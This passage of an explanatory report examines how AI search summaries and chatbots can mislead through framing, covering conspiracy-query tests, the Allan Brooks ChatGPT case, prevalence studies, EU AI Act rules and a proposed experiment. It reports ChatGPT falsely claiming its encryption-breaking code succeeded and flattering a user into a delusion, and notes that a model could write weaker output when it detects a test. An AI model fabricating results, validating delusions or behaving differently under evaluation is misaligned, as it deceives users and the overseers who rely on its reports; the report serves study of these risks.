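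With only 40 summaries, the true rate behind that 12.5% could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 26%, and a difference of five to none is borderline evidence that Google treats the two theories differently. It may do so because researchers criticised it in 2015 for giving chemtrails too much visibility, and it demoted the pages concerned. Kasianenko and colleagues conclude that Google could extend such safeguards to newer theories. But the difference could also arise because an older theory has had more time to attract rebuttals, which a summary can draw on.

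The wording of a query changed the explanation in the summary. Summaries differed most from those for general queries when a query mentioned a lesser-known claim or contained words that suggested belief, such as "15 minute city segregation". Believers' phrases also brought up more news and social media posts, and fewer government websites, than general phrases did. For a query comparing 15-minute cities with "smart cities control", the summary explained how the two kinds of city overlap, then mentioned critics' concerns about "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, which first published the researchers' article, that the summaries aim to "match content from the web to the words in your query". Someone who includes a suspected cause in a question may therefore get an answer organised around it.

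For chemtrails, though, suspicious wording more often led to a summary that tried to debunk the theory. But Kasianenko and colleagues found that the debunking was cursory and often only called the theory misinformation. Such a response gives a suspicious reader no other explanation for what she has noticed, and a bare denial did little in the warehouse fire experiments.

True material can also mislead readers. Parker reports that 46 sets of chemtrails results linked to a 2012 question on the European Parliament's website. The question listed the theory's main themes, but the answer refuting them was behind a link that was easy to miss. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) describes an earlier stage of the project, in which the query "fake clouds" returned a general account of geoengineering, or deliberate attempts to alter the climate. Research on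 geoengineering is real, but a reader who already suspects that some clouds are fake could take the account as confirmation. The researchers recorded only what Google showed, so they did not measure whether readers took it that way.

### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got more encouraging results in a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether something had happened, and the other assumed that it had and asked, for example, why. In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots and four search engines.

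The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three quarters of the time. In one case, pro-Russian outlets had blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic monastery in Ukraine. The testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, a question about the cause of something that never happened. All the chatbots they tried it on rejected the premise, as did Google's summary.

Search summaries did worse than the chatbots overall. Google's debunked the false narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Ordinary search links left false narratives unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the summaries did. However, a page of links passed if it had one relevant link that did not simply repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. Because this standard is generous to ordinary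 search, the chatbots' advantage over it is probably real, and the summaries' disadvantage may be smaller than it looks.

To count as a successful debunking, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

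The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in the same month. Several models gave misinformation about false claims circulating online, even after Full Fact had published articles about those claims. Both tests mainly checked whether an AI repeats false facts, and we can learn little from either about long conversations, in which each answer builds on the ones before.

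### Three weeks with a chatbot

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Within two weeks, he was warning security agencies that he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. Journalists at The New York Times analysed the full transcript of 300 hours of conversation over 21 days. Their article is available from DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives further dated extracts.

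The theory began with a remark by Brooks that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT praised the remark, and the two developed it into the idea that numbers change over time. Brooks mostly supplied loose ideas, and ChatGPT supplied technical language, computer code and a growing list of applications. He had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to some of his objections.

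| Reason to doubt the theory | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Brooks had not finished high school | Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either |
| Brooks wanted proof | It reported that a simulation had broken standard encryption |
| The theory might exist only within a role-play | The discovery was real, and so new that it felt like a dream |
| Almost none of the experts he contacted replied | The findings were so serious that people were not responding |
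| His brother thought he was manic | Not everyone was ready to understand |

ChatGPT's account of the simulation was a false factual claim. ChatGPT had started by writing real programs to attack encryption, but when these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded. Brooks could not read the code, and he had used ChatGPT for years without finding much reason to distrust it. Part of his belief may therefore have been a reasonable response to invented evidence.

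The other answers gave Brooks ways to interpret the evidence against the theory, but no evidence for it. Suppose that an expert has a 10% chance of replying to a message about a genuine discovery and a 1% chance of replying to one about a worthless theory. If 30 experts stay silent, someone who was 90% sure his discovery was genuine should now be only 34% sure. ChatGPT's explanation made their silence seem just as likely if the discovery was genuine, so Brooks had no reason to lower his confidence. But the explanation depended on an added assumption that itself needed evidence.

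These answers also supported each other. If Brooks had broken the world's encryption, security agencies had a reason to keep quiet and watch him. On 17 May, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by at least one such agency was "now probable", and he began checking the street for a black van. His friends' enthusiasm was little independent evidence, because they were reacting to screenshots of the same conversation.

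Brooks consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time, he later said, he asked leading questions. Gemini replied that if the theory was viable, he would have a mind "almost unprecedented in human history", which briefly comforted him. The second time, on 24 May, he described the claims neutrally and asked how likely they were to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that they were true at close to 0%. He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's answers to the other, and ChatGPT eventually said that the discoveries were false.

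The journalists gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation and had them write the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. They concluded that Gemini had earlier identified the story as a fantasy because it was given the whole story at once instead of helping to build it. The first consultation suggests that the neutral question mattered too.

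The case does not show that the story alone caused the belief. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks is suing OpenAI, so he has an interest in how people interpret the case, but the transcript does not depend on his memory.

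### How common such conversations are

The best estimate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion or invented information. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had come to hold a distorted belief. At the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried a severe risk.

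These rates could be too low, because a user can adopt a false belief without showing it in the conversation. They could also be too high, because the AI that rated the conversations may have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Its ratings were usually within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would produce about two thirds of the severe total.

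Many of the severe cases resemble the Brooks conversation. In one group, users thought somebody was persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a coordinated plot. Sharma and colleagues found that the distortion usually grew during the conversation as users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. Their summaries of users who adopted such beliefs include remarks like "this makes so much sense" and "the puzzle pieces are fitting together".

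OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, a figure that NPR (2026) reported but could not verify. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, but the estimate does not show how many of them would have had these signs anyway. Far fewer cases are documented. Fortune (2025) mentions at least 17 reports of people who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. According to Milton, the support group that Brooks helps to run had more than 200 members by January 2026, including some who had joined because of a relative. People who still believe their chatbot's story are unlikely to appear in either count.

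All these figures predate the models released later in 2026. Sharma and colleagues found that several kinds of moderate and severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had chosen to rate, but they could not determine why.

### Flattery and explanation

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, applied the company's safety tools to more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of them and flattered him as unique in 91%. Because so much flattery was mixed into the explanations, we can't tell from the transcript alone which of the two convinced him.

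Experiments can partly separate the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. Chatbots that agreed with participants made their views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The one-sided presentation of facts caused the changes in opinion, and validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what they heard.

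A study of personal conflicts had a compatible result. In three experiments with 2,405 people, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that a single conversation with an overly agreeable AI made people more certain that they were right. The effect came from the AI endorsing what the person had done, and giving it a warmer tone made no difference, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*.

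Much of flattery's effect may therefore come from keeping people in the conversation, while the content of the answers changes their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common way in which Claude risked distorting beliefs was "sycophantic validation", and that outright fabrication was rare. This could mean that flattery plays a larger part, but their examples of validation include treating a glitch as evidence of a plot, which is a causal explanation as well as agreement. No study has yet varied agreement and causal explanation independently in a long conversation.

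Agreement from a chatbot is poor evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot will probably agree with a user who suggests that films are getting longer, and also with one who suggests that they are getting shorter. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

### Whether AI can reach the people it might persuade

Felix Simon argues that changing minds is easier in an experiment than in everyday life. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a persuader in everyday life has to get people's attention first, and they must be willing to talk. Most people also already have views, which are harder to shift. Suppose an AI moves paid participants by 10 points, but only 2% of the people a campaign approaches would talk to it. Even if it persuaded that 2% just as well, the average shift among everyone approached would be 0.2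 points.

However, people increasingly ask AI questions themselves, or get an AI's answer when they only meant to search the web. Google's AI summaries reach more than 2 billion users, who may not realise that an AI wrote them (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that the summaries spread from 7 countries to 229 between 2024 and 2025, and that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to over 66%. Nobody had to compete for Brooks's attention, and his existing views were no obstacle because the story grew out of his own remarks.

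This reply answers only part of Simon's argument. A political campaign cannot choose what somebody else's chatbot tells users. It can fill the web with pages that support its story, but NPR's results suggest that chatbots reject most such propaganda. The limits Simon describes should therefore hold back a campaign that wants to persuade strangers more than they hold back a false explanation that a user has asked for. They also matter less to the company that runs a chatbot, because it already has its users' attention and controls the chatbot's instructions.

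Propagandists may have more success with claims that few reliable sources have covered. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones. This often happens just after an event, when many people want an explanation and nobody has had time to check one.

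## Tests and rules for manipulation by AI

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned some forms of manipulation by AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists manipulation among nine prohibited practices. The ban clearly covers a chatbot that ruins people with lies. It could also cover one that misleads them with a coherent story made of true claims, but the manipulation would be much harder to prove.

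### The four conditions of the ban

The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, applies only if four conditions hold at once. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, they are roughly these:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
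3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or such harm is reasonably likely.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

In an invented case, a woman who takes pills for high blood pressure asks a chatbot why she is always tired. It tells her that tiredness is a known side effect of the pills, that hers began a month after she started taking them, and that their manufacturer once paid to settle a lawsuit. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out that the lawsuit was about a different drug and that the night shifts she has mentioned could also explain her tiredness. She concludes that the pills are making her ill and the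 company is hiding it, so she stops taking them and has a stroke.

A company offered this chatbot to the public, and a stroke is a significant harm. It is less clear whether the chatbot used a deceptive technique. The European Commission defines such techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. The Commission also cites a consumer-law ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The truth of the chatbot's claims would therefore not be a complete defence.

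The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. The Commission points out that a model can learn deceptive techniques in training because they improve its performance. But the Commission may excuse the provider of a chatbot that gives misleading information only incidentally, especially if the provider has warned users about the chatbot's limitations, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. A company that sells a health chatbot could hardly rely on this exception, but the provider of a general-purpose chatbot might be able to when a user happens to ask about her pills.

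The company could also argue that this was lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. The Commission describes persuasion as open about the system's aims, based on relevant and accurate information, and supportive of people's ability to judge for themselves. The chatbot's statements were accurate, and the woman could check each of them. A regulator could reply that she had no way of noticing what was missing. The Commission lists misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest, as an example of a subliminal technique. However, it wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the highest fines and, in its view, interfere most seriously with other people's freedoms.

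### Proving that a story changed a decision

The ban applies only when manipulation affects a decision, so a false belief alone does not break it. Suppose that 50 in 1,000 patients stop taking their pills without talking to the chatbot, and 60 in 1,000 stop after talking to it. The chatbot has then caused ten more in every 1,000 to stop, but nobody can tell whether this woman would have stopped without it.

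The Commission's test is whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the affected group. Authorities can also consider particular individuals when a system tailors its messages to them. But a rise from 5% to 6% might not convince a court that the chatbot appreciably impaired the average patient's judgment.

Even a much larger rise would not show whether patients were responding to the story or to the facts in it. Someone who learns that her pills can cause tiredness has a good reason to ask her doctor about them. If a plain list of the same facts made just as many patients stop, the storytelling would not be the cause, though the omissions might be. The Commission expects authorities to draw on existing scientific knowledge and methods, and an experiment comparing the story with the list could provide this evidence.

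Most of the persuasion in the conspiracy experiments would fall outside the ban because of the harm condition. A person who becomes surer that the September 11 attacks were an inside job has not suffered significant physical, psychological or financial harm as a result. The Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. It accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure, which would complicate any case about weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

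### The code of practice

Another part of the AI Act applies to beliefs as well as decisions. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks from these models that could spread widely and do serious damage. Independent experts prepared a code of practice to help companies comply. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must still obey the law.

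*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It defines the risk as making possible the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, whether the targets are large groups or individuals whose decisions have serious consequences. This can happen through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly in multi-turn conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

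Under this definition, a campaign of true but misleading stories could count as manipulation even if it led to no particular decision. But the definition gives no way to tell a distorted belief from one that has changed for good reasons. Companies that sign the code also set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The code lists signs of a sound evaluation, such as large enough samples and controls for other factors, but an experiment could have all of these and still measure only how much beliefs changed.

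CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that at the third meeting of their taskforce, signatories also discussed how to define realistic scenarios for testing, for example with chatbots or widely distributed AI-generated content.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule | Applies since | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
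| Duty to address systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcing the Act (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected breach of the ban.

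*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about the contact points they were supposed to have set up by August 2025. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that create sexual images of children or of people without their consent, and does not address persuasion.

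The duty to tell users they are talking to an AI may reduce impersonation, but it is unlikely to stop people from inferring too much from a story. Participants in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and many changed their minds anyway. The Commission accepts that deceptive techniques can have significant effects despite such notices.

### What the developers test and forbid

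In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

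Google tests its models for signs that they are approaching the threshold. If the tests raise an alert, the company assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan. A model that has reached the threshold needs a safety case, or structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google releases it to outside users. Google recommends only moderate security against theft for such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

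The threshold concerns misuse, where somebody uses the model to do harm. It would not clearly cover a chatbot that builds a false theory with a user over three weeks without anyone telling it to.

Google's study of manipulative cues, described at the start, also measured whether conversations changed people's minds. Google DeepMind (2026) bases its model testing on these evaluations. The number of cues did not consistently predict success, so a company that trained its model to use fewer cues could not assume the model had become less persuasive.

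OpenAI used to track persuasion as a dangerous capability and tested how far its models changed people's opinions. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from its safety framework and said it would manage the risk through its usage policies and the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. In 2025, the Model Spec prohibited a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. This rule addresses paltering, but not when somebody else has given the model the agenda.

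Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses paltering more directly. Under it, Claude should never try to create false impressions, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication, and should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. But a written rule does not guarantee the behaviour, as Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, almost always argued for conspiracy theories when researchers told it to.

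The table shows what each rule or test covers. Willingness means whether a model tries to manipulate people, regardless of whether it succeeds.

| Rule or test | Changes in belief | Changes in behaviour | Willingness to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Only if they affect a decision | Yes | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a source of risk |
| Google's threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
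| Google's study | Yes | Yes | Yes, through manipulative cues |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's constitution | No | No | Yes |

None of these tests compares a change in belief with the change the evidence warrants. A test that measures only how much a belief changes would give a model the same score for talking someone out of a true belief as for talking them out of an equally strong false one.

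### A test for excess belief

A better test needs cases in which researchers know what people ought to believe. It could work as follows, using invented numbers throughout:

1. A computer generates 100 records of thefts from warehouses, using probabilities that the researchers have set. The night guard is the thief in 20 of them. In 20 records, the guard swapped shifts, the camera was off and he paid back a loan soon afterwards. He is guilty in 6 of these 20.
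2. Every participant looks through the same records and learns that they are typical. She then reads about a new theft in which the same three things happened. The warranted belief in the guard's guilt is 6 out of 20, or 30%.
3. The researchers randomly assign participants to three groups. One sees only a list of the facts. The others see the list and a story that an AI has written from it, either for the guard's guilt or against it.
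4. Participants estimate the probability that the guard is guilty. The payment rule rewards accuracy, so that an honest estimate earns the most on average.

Participants also learn that chance decided which side the AI took and that it knew only the facts on the list. If the AI suggests that the guard swapped shifts to be alone with the goods, this is a guess and adds no evidence. The warranted belief is therefore 30% in all three groups. Suppose these are the results:

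| What participants saw | Average estimate | Difference from the warranted 30% | Difference from the list alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 35% | +5 points | |
| Story for guilt | 55% | +25 points | +20 points |
| Story against guilt | 20% | −10 points | −15 points |

People who read the story for guilt end up 25 points above the warranted belief. The list alone leaves people 5 points too high, so the story adds 20. The opposite story lowers belief by 15 points, but people end up only 10 points below the warranted belief because the first 5 points cancel out the list's error. If estimates within a group typically vary by about 25 points, 400 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference between two groups.

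The researchers would need many cases with different warranted beliefs, because a story can also make beliefs more accurate. Suppose the guard is guilty in 14 of the 20 matching records, so the warranted belief is 70%, but people who see only the list answer 55%. A story that raises their answer by 15 points would remove their error. The researchers should also report how far individuals are from the warranted belief. In the first case, where the warranted belief is 30%, if half of a group answered 10% and the other half 50%, the average would be exactly right even though every person was wrong.

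This design combines features of earlier experiments. Barron and Fries compared investors' estimates with known probabilities, but people wrote the persuasive stories. Marusich and colleagues had an AI explain facts that everyone could see, but did not ask it to argue for opposite conclusions from those facts.

The same test could evaluate safeguards. A truth constraint should make little difference, since the facts are already true. A warning from a monitor that looks for direct support might bring the 55% down towards 30%, but to succeed, the warning must also leave people close to 70% in the cases where the guard probably did it. If participants also had to decide whether to dismiss the guard, the researchers could count how many decisions the story changed, which is closer to what the EU's ban requires.

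### What the test would miss

A test that uses a single story about a warehouse theft doesn't measure what happens over weeks of conversation, when a user supplies some of the ideas and the AI answers each doubt as it comes up. Researchers could extend the test to several sessions, but it would be unethical to try to produce the kind of belief that Allan Brooks developed.

The test would also miss the effect of choosing which facts to reveal, because everyone sees the same facts. A second version could give the AI ten facts and let it pass on three. Researchers could still calculate the warranted belief by having the AI select facts in thousands of generated cases and counting how often the guard is guilty when the AI picks those three. But participants could reach the right answer only if they knew how the AI chose, which people rarely know outside the laboratory.

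Telling people that the AI's side was chosen at random may make them more careful than usual, so the test could underestimate the problem. A model that detects the test might also write a weaker story than it would elsewhere. The Commission treats an AI system that behaves well only during evaluations as an example of deception.

The largest gap is topics without known probabilities, including most political disputes and conspiracy theories. Nobody can calculate what people should believe about them from the evidence, and people have loyalties on these topics that they don't have toward an invented guard. Researchers could still give everyone the same evidence and randomly assign opposite stories. If the two groups' average beliefs ended at 55% and 20%, at least one average would be wrong by 17.5 points or more, as in the Johnson trial, but nobody could tell which.
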